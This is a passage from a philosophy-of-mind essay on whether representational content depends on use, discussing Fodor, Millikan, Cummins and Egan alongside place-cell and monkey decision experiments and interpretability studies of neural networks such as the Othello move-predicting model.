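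The charge is serious for the view that present access gives a representation its content. If a map represents a town correctly because it lets a visitor find the station, its correctness cannot explain how she found the station. The charge has much less force against Millikan, because she ties content to the success of earlier animals, which is a different fact from the success of this one.

### Fodor and Neander on causes

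Jerry Fodor based content on the laws that connect things in the world with mental states. Suppose that cows cause a certain state in someone, and that on dark nights horses sometimes cause it too. Fodor argued that the state means "cow", not "cow or horse", because its connection with horses depends on its connection with cows, but not the reverse. This relation is called asymmetric dependence. Horses cause the state only when they look like cows, so they wouldn't cause it if cows didn't, but cows would still cause it if horses didn't. A horse that causes the state therefore produces an error.

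This condition does not mention what the person does with the state. Ryder describes how Fodor also uses laws to deal with other problems. One is that a state that carries the information that a tuba is present also carries the information that a brass instrument is present. But a state caused by tubas but not by French horns depends by law on tubas, not on brass instruments in general. Another is to explain why a belief about a tuba is not about the pattern of light or sound that caused it. Fodor replies that almost any pattern could cause the belief, including a report in any language the person understands, and that an endless list of patterns cannot be part of a law. This answer doesn't work for simple perceptions, which may depend on a limited range of patterns.

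A pragmatist can ask why horses' causing the state depends on cows' causing it. Perhaps the reason is that the person uses the state to deal with cows and corrects herself when she finds a horse. Fodor could accept that this is how the dependence arose and still insist that content consists only in the dependence.

Neander's theory also bases content on causes, but it requires a history of selection for the system that produces the signal. If a surgeon rewired a toad so that the cells that fire for worm-like movement made it turn away, the cells would still respond to such movement, as selection favoured. Their content would therefore stay the same on her theory, whereas it would change or disappear on a theory based on present access. Her theory makes content independent of what this toad does with the state, but not of what earlier toads did, because selection presumably favoured the cells'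 response for helping toads to feed.

These philosophers disagree about which theories make content depend on use. Cummins counts Fodor's theory as a use theory because he takes it to identify a state's content with its target when a detector works properly. Simms (2004) questions this classification in *Form and Content in Mental Representation*, suggesting that Fodor and other defenders of language-like mental symbols may be Cummins's allies, since a symbol's form could also carry its content.

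### The problem of error

The claim that access gives a representation its content has difficulty explaining error, as the example of the pilot's unreset altimeter showed. The map of Barton gives the woman no access to Ashby's layout, so if the claim were true, the map should not represent Ashby at all, even incorrectly.

One reply is that the vehicle's usual pattern of access determines its content, so an occasional failure makes no difference. But what is usual depends on which occasions count. The map usually fails if the woman owns the only copy and takes it to Ashby every day, but maps of this type usually work if there are a thousand other copies in Barton. Ryder points out that the required success rate also seems to vary with the subject, since people can judge temperature more reliably than anger. We would therefore have to know what a state represents before we could know how reliable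 it should be.

Another reply follows Millikan in appealing to past success. But not every success helps to fix content. Cummins notes that a chess program might do well because it wrongly rejected a move whose consequences it had also misrepresented. A theorist has to count only the successes that happened because the vehicle matched the world. Opponents can then say that the match preceded and explains the success, so the match is the real source of content. Millikan can reply that a vehicle matches many things in many ways, and past success picks out one of these matches. This seems the best of the replies, but accepting it means giving up the idea that content depends on the access a user has now.

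Appealing instead to the access the user would have in suitable conditions threatens to be circular, as Ryder explains. Recognising tubas requires good light and recognising stars requires darkness, so we need to know what a state represents before we can say which conditions suit it. Similarly, we call Barton the suitable place to use the map of Barton because we already know which town the map shows.

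A pragmatist could avoid some of these difficulties by looking at the action that the vehicle guides. The woman uses the map and walks west from the church to find the station. She can succeed only if the station is west of the church, so that is the map's content for her, and it can be false the first time she uses the map. This account fits the example well, but it relies on her wanting to reach the station, and a desire has content too. Extending the account to a rat would require explaining what the rat is trying to do without presupposing content.

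Perlman's *Conceptual Flux* is more radical. It argues that no naturalistic theory of content allows for misrepresentation, and proposes a pragmatic view that does without it. On this view, to identify an "error" is to replace an old concept with a new one. This might describe a child who calls foxes "dogs" and later learns to tell them apart. It is less convincing for someone who mistakes a horse for a cow at night and realizes her mistake in the morning, because her concept of a cow stays the same.

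Cummins has another objection to measuring correctness by usefulness. In a small atlas, a map that distorts some features and omits others may serve readers better than an accurate one too crowded to read. A field mouse may do better with a quick system that often mistakes crows for hawks than with a slow one that makes fewer mistakes. If "accurate" just meant "effective", we could not say that a less accurate representation is sometimes more effective. Pragmatists can avoid this objection by using access to settle what a vehicle's content is, and then judging the vehicle's accuracy by how well that content fits the target.

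### Information or representation

A pragmatist can say that the strengths of the rat's connections carried information about path lengths before the rat used those strengths, but did not yet represent the lengths. The rat could therefore learn to use information that was already there.

Suppose one connection has the strength appropriate to a 2-metre path, but its path is 4 metres long. When the rat starts choosing routes by strength, it will take that path by mistake, and it is natural to say that the connection misrepresents the path's length. Before then, the connection only fails to fit a pattern that the others fit. Cummins cannot easily call this an error, because on his theory a representation is in error only when the system applies it to a target, and having a target depends on a function.

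Cummins and the pragmatist therefore agree about much of what happens in the rat. Both would expect a rat whose connections match the lengths of the routes to learn to take shorter routes sooner than a rat whose connections do not, so comparing the two rats would not decide between their views. Millikan treats part of her disagreement with Cummins as verbal, and suggests reading "isomorph" wherever he writes "representation". Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, describes a similar "apparent conflict" about scientific models, between views that emphasise objective relations such as similarity and views that emphasise what people do with models.

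The choice of word can still matter. *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* discusses the worry that using one technical term for different biological functions makes psychological explanations harder to tell apart from other kinds. If "representation" covers every correspondence in a brain, finding a representation tells us little about the animal's psychology.

Changing the word would not remove every disagreement. Suppose the rat's brain sets the strength of each connection according to how long the path takes to run. The strengths also match the paths' lengths, but only because longer paths usually take longer. On Fodor's theory, the strengths seem to represent running times even before the rat uses them, so if mud slows the rat on a short path, its connection will still represent the time correctly, and the path's length will be irrelevant to whether it is correct. A pragmatist who relies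 on present use would say that the strengths carry information about both time and length but represent neither until the rat uses them to save time or distance.

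## Signals in the brain that can be read but may not be used

Researchers can test some of these ideas on Van Gulick's own example, the rat hippocampus. Its place cells fire when the rat is in particular spots, so researchers can use the cells' activity to tell where the rat is. This does not establish that the rat uses the cells to find its way.

### Reading a rat's position

A cell's place field is the part of the animal's surroundings where the cell mostly fires. Different cells have different fields, so each spot has its own pattern of activity across many cells. To build a decoder, researchers record the cells while tracking the animal's position, then work backwards from firing to position.

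Suppose that when a rat is at the west end of a track, cell A fires 8 times a second on average and cell B fires twice. At the east end, A averages one spike a second and B averages 6. During one second, A fires 6 times and B fires 3 times. If spikes occur independently, a cell with an average of r spikes fires n times with probability rⁿe⁻ʳ/n!. For each end, we multiply the probabilities for the two cells. Dividing the west result by the east result gives (8⁶ × 2³ × e⁻¹⁰) ÷ (1⁶ × 6³ × e⁻⁷), or about 480. If the rat visits both ends equally often, it is about 480 times as likely to be at the west end as at the east end.

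Real decoders use many more cells. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) recorded from rats running through a virtual arena and trained a neural network to estimate their position every tenth of a second. On data held back from training, the estimates accounted for 78% to 88% of the variation in position.

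Much of this success depends on the researchers, who know where the rat was during training and decide which cells to record and how to combine them. Decoding can work even if no part of the rat's brain combines the same cells in the same way. Someone can tell from an electricity meter when a family goes to bed, even if nobody in the house looks at it. Likewise, an experimenter can use a decoder to learn the rat's position, whether or not the cells give the rat access to that information.

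*MINT* (2025), which describes software for analysing neural recordings, warns that animals may use little or none of the sensory information that their neurons carry. It offers a measure, intersection information, that counts only information that concerns both the stimulus and the animal's choice. This helps narrow down which signals the animal might use, but the measure still relies on correlation, so a cell that merely receives a copy of a decision made elsewhere could score highly.

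*Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) points out that a decoder fitted to one day's activity gets steadily worse over the following days, although the animal still performs its task well. The animal's brain must either read the cells differently from the decoder or keep adjusting how it reads them.

Finding the same information in two brain areas does not show that it has the same role in both. In *Linking neural population formatting to function* (2025), two areas of the cortex both carried information about visual motion and about reward, but electrically stimulating each area changed behaviour in a different way. To find out what information an animal uses, researchers have to change the neural activity and see whether behaviour changes as expected from its supposed content.

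### Changing the activity of place cells

When a mouse is awake, its place cells fire mostly in their fields, so rewarding a cell's firing also rewards being in that place. De Lavilléon and colleagues (2015) separated the two in *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells* by rewarding the firing during sleep, when place cells fire even though the animal is somewhere else. For an hour of sleep, the firing of one chosen place cell triggered electrical stimulation of a reward pathway in the mouse's brain. After waking, the mice spent four to five times as long in that cell's field as before and reached it sooner. Two other mice, for which the stimulation turned out not to be rewarding, developed no preference.

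The main result comes from only five mice, and the researchers were not blind to the conditions. They report P = 0.043, using an approximation that is poor for so few animals. All five mice changed in the same direction, which would happen in about 1 of every 16 such experiments if increases and decreases were equally likely.

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) raise the separate problem that the stimulation probably also rewarded activity elsewhere in the brain that coincided with the cell's firing. The cell may only have marked the moments when a wider pattern of activity connected with that place recurred.

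Robinson and colleagues therefore used light to activate chosen cells directly. Their mice ran along a two-metre virtual corridor and received sugar water if they waited and licked in a particular zone. About halfway along, before the mice reached this reward zone, the researchers activated cells whose place fields lay in it. On average only about 15 of the cells responded, but the mice licked more at that point, as if they had already arrived. Activating a larger number of cells without place fields did not have this effect. When the researchers instead activated cells with place fields at the start of the corridor, the mice ran past the reward zone more often.

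This is much better evidence that mice use place cells, because the mice made the errors that the cells' supposed content predicts. But it does not settle what that content is. Cells for the reward zone normally fire while a mouse is slowing down and licking, and cells for the start fire while it is running fast, so the light may have prompted those actions without giving the mouse a false impression of where it was. The overrunning counts somewhat against this explanation, since it happened after the one-second stimulation had ended.

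Lai and colleagues used their decoder to let rats move through the arena without relying on their legs. They disconnected the treadmill from the virtual scene and placed the rat wherever the decoder estimated it to be. To reach a goal, the rat had to produce place-cell activity associated with a location other than its own. Three of the four rats succeeded, in an average of 15.1 seconds, compared with 6.9 seconds when they ran. In a second task, the same three rats stayed in the middle of the arena and used their place cells to move a virtual object to a goal and hold it there.

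The researchers checked whether the rats were only raising or lowering their overall neural activity. They randomly reassigned the recorded spikes among the cells and ran the result through the decoder. The simulated journeys took much longer, so it mattered which cells had fired. The rats also needed little training, which suggests that they were using a code they already had.

These results show that rats can control the activity of their place cells, but engineers supplied the connection between that activity and movement, so the results do not show what uses this activity in ordinary navigation. According to *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior* (2024), surprisingly little is known about which pathways out of the hippocampus carry the information that guides behaviour. Anyone who says that place cells have a consumer can so far identify it only roughly.

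Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, used no moving scene. Six rats stayed near the centre of a maze and could collect a reward there whenever a decoder detected activity associated with the far end of one arm. A tone announced the reward, but nothing indicated which place the rats had to represent. This activity became about twice as common as in earlier sessions, when the rats earned rewards by turning their heads. It usually jumped to the far end without passing through the places in between.

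Coulter and colleagues' experiment is awkward for the view that present access determines content. The brain activity helped the rats get a reward at the centre of the maze, and they did not have to do anything at the end of the arm. If the activity's content depended on what it enabled them to do on that occasion, it should have been about the reward in front of them. A defender of this view would have to say that the activity is about the end of the arm because of what it enables rats to do at other times.

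### When rats can do without the map

Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, come closest to testing Van Gulick's example. Their rats had to remember which of six sand-filled wells contained food that day. In one version, the rats started from different sides of the arena, so they needed to know where the well was in relation to the room. In the other, they started from the same side all session and could learn a direction relative to their own bodies. When the researchers hid the surrounding landmarks behind curtains, the performance of rats trained on the first version fell to chance, while rats trained on the second did as well as before.

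Rats had place cells in both versions, although a higher proportion of cells were place cells in the first. Using light to silence part of the hippocampus just before the rats set off caused errors only in the version that required a map of the room. A decoder might therefore find a map in the brain of a rat that is not using it to choose a route. The experiment tested only which well the rat chose, so the rat might still use the map for something else, such as noticing that food has moved.

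A rat may also be able to navigate flexibly without its place cells. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals without a working hippocampus could take new routes to a goal that stayed in the same place. In Gobbo and colleagues' task, by contrast, the well with the food changed daily, so the animals may have needed the hippocampus to remember the latest location rather than to work out a route. If so, seeing a rat take a new route is not enough to show that it is using the map in its hippocampus.

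### A decision signal that monkeys seemed not to need

The clearest apparent case of a readable but unused signal comes from monkeys. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues trained two monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and to answer by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity rises or falls gradually while a monkey watches the pattern, as it would if the area were adding up the evidence.

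The researchers measured how well each cell's firing predicted the monkey's choice across trials with the same stimulus, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into one area at a time and measured how sensitive the monkeys' choices remained to the motion.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for predicting the choice | 0.54 | 0.70 |
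| Sessions with the drug | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7%, not statistically significant |

LIP activity predicted the monkeys' decisions better than activity in the other area did, but the monkeys apparently didn't need LIP to make those decisions. The drug did silence the cells near the injection. It also made the monkeys less likely to look towards the affected side in another task, where they could choose either target freely. Katz and colleagues suggest that the decision signals in LIP may come from elsewhere, or may be a product of long training.

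Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that other parts of the brain had taken over. They silenced about one and a half times as much of the cortex in four monkeys and looked separately at the first hundred trials. The monkeys were now biased against the target on the affected side. In sessions with a clear bias, they at first got only about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on that side, compared with 80% to 100% when it was on the other. The bias had almost disappeared by about the 500th trial, although the silenced cells had not recovered. In the three monkeys given muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions.

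An average over a whole session could therefore hide a real effect. Brain scans support this explanation. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes a study in which researchers silenced LIP on one side. When the monkeys then chose a target on the affected side, several other areas in both hemispheres became more active.

Katz and colleagues had looked for compensation within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the earlier injections probably missed many of the relevant cells, which would have weakened the effect and sped up compensation. But their own results do not show that LIP adds up evidence. They found a bias against one side but no consistent loss of sensitivity, and a monkey paying less attention to that side might behave the same way. Jeurissen and colleagues answer that LIP in the other hemisphere still had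 the evidence for both targets, so one should expect a bias.

Two other studies make it more likely that the signal is used. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023), silencing the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, made LIP activity build up for longer and reach a higher level before the decision ended. This suggests that a mechanism downstream of LIP ends the decision when the activity is high enough, as a consumer of the signal would. *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* (2022) reports that mice accumulated evidence less well when researchers silenced any of several areas, including the parietal cortex, though mice and monkeys may differ.

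LIP probably contributes to these decisions but is not essential to them. A brain can use a signal and still manage without it, as someone who normally follows a map can ask for directions if she loses it. Conversely, silencing one area can disrupt others that depend on it, so an impairment does not prove that the silenced cells performed the impaired function themselves.

### What would count against each position

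The rats in Gobbo and colleagues' second task had place cells but did not seem to need them to choose a well. The positions differ on whether those cells represented the arena and on what evidence is relevant to that question.

| Position | Did the cells represent the arena? | What would count against the position |
|---|---|---|
| Present access makes content | For the researcher, but not for the rat unless it used them in some other way | Errors that make sense only if a signal keeps its content when it gives the animal no access |
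| Millikan: past success with consumers fixes content | Yes, if matching places is how such cells helped earlier rats, or this rat as it learned | Evidence that the cells persisted for some other reason |
| Cummins: structure fixes content | Yes, if relations among the cells' activity mirror relations among places | Evidence that the activity does not preserve those relations |
| Egan: theorists assign content | Researchers may say so if it helps to explain what the rat can do | One content that explains the results better than its rivals, whatever researchers want to explain |

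Robinson and colleagues' findings in mice are a problem for the simplest form of the first position. The activated cells gave a mouse halfway along the corridor no access to its real location, yet its licking makes sense if the cells indicated the reward zone. As with Coulter and colleagues' rats, a defender of this position would have to appeal to the access that such cells usually give.

Millikan's account fits the same result well, provided that something in the mouse had learned to respond to these cells because their firing matched the mouse's position. If the cells had helped earlier mice only by timing their movements, for example, they would have a different content under her theory. Finding the pathway that reads the cells would make this easier to check.

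For Cummins, content depends on whether place cells' activity has the right structure, not on what an animal does with the signal. If cells with neighbouring fields tend to fire together, for instance, that pattern could mirror which places adjoin. So none of these interventions could refute his view, and evidence that animals use place cells does not support it over the others.

Egan's view is the hardest to test in this way. She can accept every result as part of the causal explanation and still say that researchers choose whether to describe the activated cells as representing "the reward zone", "sugar water here" or "time to lick". A further experiment could make "time to lick" a less attractive description. Researchers could teach the mice in their home cages that sugar water makes them ill, then activate the same cells halfway along the corridor. If the cells merely trigger licking,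 the mice should still lick. If the mice don't lick, the cells must do more than trigger a movement, whether the researchers set out to explain navigation or feeding.

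## Whether activations in a neural network represent anything

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. Neuroscientists can record only some of an animal's neurons and silence them only imprecisely, while researchers studying an artificial network can read any activation exactly, set it to any value and run the network again. These researchers can therefore test much more precisely whether a network uses a signal, but they still have to decide what it would take for the signal to represent something, and for whom.

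At least three things could count as the user of a layer's activations. A researcher with a probe can use them to learn about the input. The later layers compute the output from them, so those layers may be consumers in the way that a frog's tongue mechanism is. The whole system, such as a chatbot that answers questions, may also be a user.

### A number that only the researcher uses

Suppose a small network estimates taxi fares. One layer holds two numbers, x₁ for the length of the trip in miles and x₂ for the number of passengers, and the output is 2 × x₁, the fare in pounds. For a trip of 3 miles with 5 passengers, the layer holds (3, 5) and the fare is £6. A researcher trains a probe that reads the number of passengers from this layer correctly every time. But if she changes x₂ from 5 to 1, the fare is still £6. Changing x₁ from 3 to 4 raises it to £8.

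So x₂ gives the researcher epistemic access to the number of passengers but gives the rest of the network no access to anything. In Van Gulick's terms, it may represent the passengers for her but not for the later layers.

Real networks are harder to test. If the fare went up only for more than six passengers, a researcher who tried values from 1 to 6 would wrongly conclude that the network ignored x₂.

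Some philosophers would be satisfied with the probe because they think representing is just carrying information. On that view, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues, there is no special barrier to language models' representing the world. But this standard is so low that a printed sentence would represent its own grammar as well as the network does. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the vectors that a language model computes for a sentence contain, under a mild assumption, the same amount of information about a grammatical property as the sentence itself.

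### Harding's three conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets a higher standard. She suggests that a layer's activations represent a property of the input if they meet three conditions:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
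- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

The number x₂ meets the first condition but not the second. Harding draws the conditions from existing theories, including Shea's, and regards them as building blocks for a theory rather than a complete definition. She mainly aims to explain how researchers can test them.

To test whether activations carry information about a property, researchers look for a probe that predicts the property on inputs it was not trained on. The amount of information is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, or I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where Z is the property and h is the activations. For example, if the property is whether a sentence's subject is singular, and half of the sentences have a singular subject, the initial uncertainty is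 1 bit. A probe that is always right leaves no uncertainty, so the activations carry 1 bit of information about the property.

Testing whether a network uses the information in its activations requires changing those activations. BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, assigns a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". One hypothesis is that it represents "man" as singular. A researcher can alter the activations so that a probe's probability for "singular" drops from 95% to 50%. If BERT was using this information, it should now assign about equal probability to the two verbs.

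This test has two difficulties. The first is that researchers know every calculation the later layers perform, but not how those calculations treat a property such as being singular, so a probe is only a stand-in for them. Harding therefore wants the intervention to reduce the information available to every plausible probe. She suggests favouring the smallest successful probes, and linear ones, which only add up weighted activations. The second difficulty is that the intervention must leave other information intact. If it damaged BERT's information about which noun was the subject, BERT might choose verbs less accurately even if it had never used the noun's number.

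Harding also notes that a single message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. For the same reason, an economist needs a key to read the Phillips machine. In a network, the relevant way of decoding an activation is whatever the later layers do with it.

The third condition is meant to help explain failures. Harding imagines a researcher who explains BERT's wrong judgment that "John danced waltzes across the room" is ungrammatical by saying that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. On her account, a state is incorrect if it leads the later layers to process an input as though it had a property it lacks. If x₂ were 4 when a taxi held 5 people, the probe would mislead the researcher, but the later layers would not process the input as though the taxi held the wrong number of people.

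Other accounts drop this condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. They seem right that the condition adds little as a test, since a state that correlates imperfectly with a property will almost certainly sometimes mislead the later layers that respond to it. But a theory of content still has to explain why this counts as an error.

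*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding makes representation relative to a task. She does this deliberately, so that researchers can apply her tests without first settling whether a model's states refer to the world. Van Gulick need not object, since he allows that representation may also be relative to the user's goals.

### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known test case is a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs already on the board.

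In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network with the architecture of a language model on 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. They gave it only the names of the squares where players had placed discs, never the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, the move it ranked first was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made errors just 0.02% of the time, so the network had not simply memorised games.

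Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. They used linear probes and more powerful nonlinear ones, and tried both on an untrained network with random weights for comparison.

| Lowest error in any layer | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The comparison shows that the nonlinear probe was not computing the board state by itself. If it had been, it should have done nearly as well on the untrained network, whose activations probably also preserve the list of moves.

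To test whether the network used this information, the researchers picked a square and altered the activations until the probe classified it as a different colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. On boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. Success on these impossible boards is especially good evidence, because they could not have appeared in the training data.

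These results satisfy Harding's conditions about as well as any experiment could. After the intervention, the network's state was false of the game so far, and the network made the predictions that would have been right if the state had been true. Robinson and colleagues' mice made a similar mistake when they licked halfway along the corridor.

### "Black" or "mine"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. That failure had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. They trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached only about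 75%.

The difference arises because a linear probe can add two variables but cannot multiply them. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour is m × t, where +1 means black, so a linear probe cannot find the colour even if the activations contain both m and t. It can still find the empty squares. After 30 moves, 34 of the 64 squares hold discs. A probe that recognised all 30 empty squares and guessed the colour of each disc would be right about 47 squares on average, or 73%, which is close to what the linear probes achieved.

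Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predictions more simply, by adding a fixed vector to the activations in each layer to turn one square from "yours" to "mine". The predictions then had an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Changing an occupied square to "empty" gave an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

A nonlinear probe can read black and white almost as well, so decoding alone does not determine whether the content is "black" or "mine". How the network uses the state favours "mine". Which moves are legal depends on whose discs are whose, not on their colour, and the same vector works whichever side is about to move. Nanda and colleagues discovered, rather than stipulated, that an explanation of how the network chooses its moves is simpler if the state means "mine". This holds even if, as Egan could reply, someone explaining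 the game to spectators might still prefer to talk about black and white.

The network does not always seem to need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the full board did. They suggest that the network may have a simpler way to find legal moves when few squares are left. But changing the board state in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. A state can contribute to a result without being the only way to reach it, as with the monkeys' decision signals.

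More recently, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the findings to other networks. It tests seven language models and reports up to 99% accuracy in matching their internal features to the board without labelled examples. This is evidence that the models contain information about the board, but interventions are needed to show that each model uses it. Whether any of these networks represents boards, when its inputs are only the names of squares, depends on the same questions about reference that Putnam's talking machine raises.

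### States that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look for the effects of activations from the start, using a method from the AI company Anthropic called the Jacobian lens. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures an activation's average causal effect on later outputs, across many contexts, to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

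A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For the taxi network's final step it is (2, 0), because the fare rises by £2 for each unit of x₁ and does not depend on x₂. A method based on the Jacobian would ignore x₂, however well a probe could read it. It therefore builds something like Harding's second condition into the decoder.

Averaging an activation's effects across contexts can hide the fact that the network uses it. If an activation makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though the network uses it every time. The colour of an Othello disc might have effects like this, since a black disc helps Black trap discs on one turn but can be captured on the next.

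Gurnee and colleagues call the set of states they found the "J-space". According to Bownds, they claim that these states are available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most of the model's processing remains automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the states to the brain activity that people can describe and control. Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) describes the J-space as a reportable part of the activity in a band of middle layers.

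This work makes it more plausible to treat the whole model as the user of a state, because many kinds of later processing can draw on that state. But a model that can report its own state has access to it in roughly Block's sense, not Van Gulick's, and that kind of access does not settle what the state is about.

Suppose an activation makes a model likely to say "spider". It might represent spiders, or it might just prepare the model to produce the word, as the mice's place cells might just have prompted them to lick. To find out which, researchers could ask the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then replace the activation with the one for "ant". If the answer changed from eight to six, the activation would be doing more than preparing the model to say the animal's name. The flexible use that Gurnee and colleagues report is evidence of this kind. But the lens still identifies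 the activation's content by a word, so this evidence doesn't establish that the activation is connected to spiders more directly than the word is.

A state also doesn't have to be reportable to have content. A model might use a noun's grammatical number to choose a verb without being able to report this, and that would satisfy Harding's conditions.

### Putnam's rock

Probes and interventions pair states of a network with something else, such as squares on a board. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that such pairings are far too easy to find. He claimed to prove that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. An open system, such as a rock, is one that its surroundings can affect.

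A British traffic light is a simple automaton that cycles through four states: red, red and amber together, green, and amber. Putnam argued that a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching it. We can therefore label the rock's states from 12:00 to 12:08 as s₁ to s₈, one for each minute, and pair each with a state of the traffic light.

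| State of the traffic light | State of the rock |
|---|---|
| Red | s₁ or s₅ |
| Red and amber | s₂ or s₆ |
| Green | s₃ or s₇ |
| Amber | s₄ or s₈ |

Over the eight minutes, the rock goes through the traffic light's cycle twice. The same method would pair the rock with any other automaton, including one that was supposed to have a mind. Putnam concluded that having a mind takes more than implementing the right automaton. The theorem is also a problem for the view that a mirrored structure is enough for content.

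Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that implementation also depends on what would happen in other circumstances. Another possible reply is that "s₁ or s₅" is not a real kind of state, as Lewis would say of the arbitrary classes in the permutation argument. Chalmers does not rely on this reply because he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

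A working traffic light would go from red to red-and-amber even if the weather changed. The rock went from s₁ to s₂ only because of the conditions that morning, and if someone had thrown it into a fire at 12:01, it would have done something else. The traffic light may also have rules that did not apply during those eight minutes, such as flashing amber after a fault and then returning to red, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules.

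Chalmers then shows that a rock could meet this objection if it contained a clock that runs through its states whatever happens and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and other settings of the dial can stand for states that did not occur. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs. Chalmers takes this to show that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

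Adding inputs, such as a button for pedestrians, makes the requirement harder to meet, because the next state must now depend on whether someone presses the button. But a device that always displays 0 would still count as implementing a program that checks whether each number it receives is prime and then displays 0 whatever the result. The device would need only a dial and a record of its inputs. Chalmers therefore requires a system's state to have separate parts that can vary independently and affect one another as the parts of the program do. A rock, like almost all systems, lacks the right parts for a complex program.

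*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system follows the trace of a program (the series of states the program goes through on one run). Chalmers accepts that a rock can match a trace but denies that this amounts to implementing the program. He seems right, at least about use. The taxi network ignores x₂ because changing x₂ would make no difference, and a record of a single run could not show that.

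### Interventions with unrestricted mappings

The taxi network shows why Putnam's argument applies even to interventions, which test what would happen if an activation were different. Its layer holds x₁ and x₂, but we can also describe it by u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₂. For the 3-mile trip with 5 passengers, u is 8 and v is 5. This description loses no information, since x₁ = u − v.

If v changes from 5 to 4 while u stays at 8, then x₁ and x₂ are both 4, and the fare rises from £6 to £8. Since v is the number of passengers, a researcher could report that the network uses the number of passengers after all. Whether an intervention changes only x₂ depends on what else the researcher holds fixed, which differs between descriptions of the layer.

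Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study the general form of this problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test whether a network follows a certain algorithm, researchers often translate its activations into a new description, as we did with u and v. They take the part that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables and replace its value with the one it has on another input. Then they translate the result back into activations and let the network finish. The score is the proportion of cases in which the output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm.

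Sutter and colleagues prove that if researchers may use any reversible translation, they can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof's other main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for each output, every layer has some activations that would produce it. Roughly, since the activations identify the input, a complicated enough translation can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and map the result to activations that produce the right output. The translation then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

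The effect also appears in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for this task to models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and got a score of 100%. With linear translations, the score came close to 100% only in a fully trained model. The researchers calculated these scores on sentences they had not used to fit the translations, so ordinary testing on new examples did not expose the problem. Testing on sentences with new names exposed it, because the score fell sharply.

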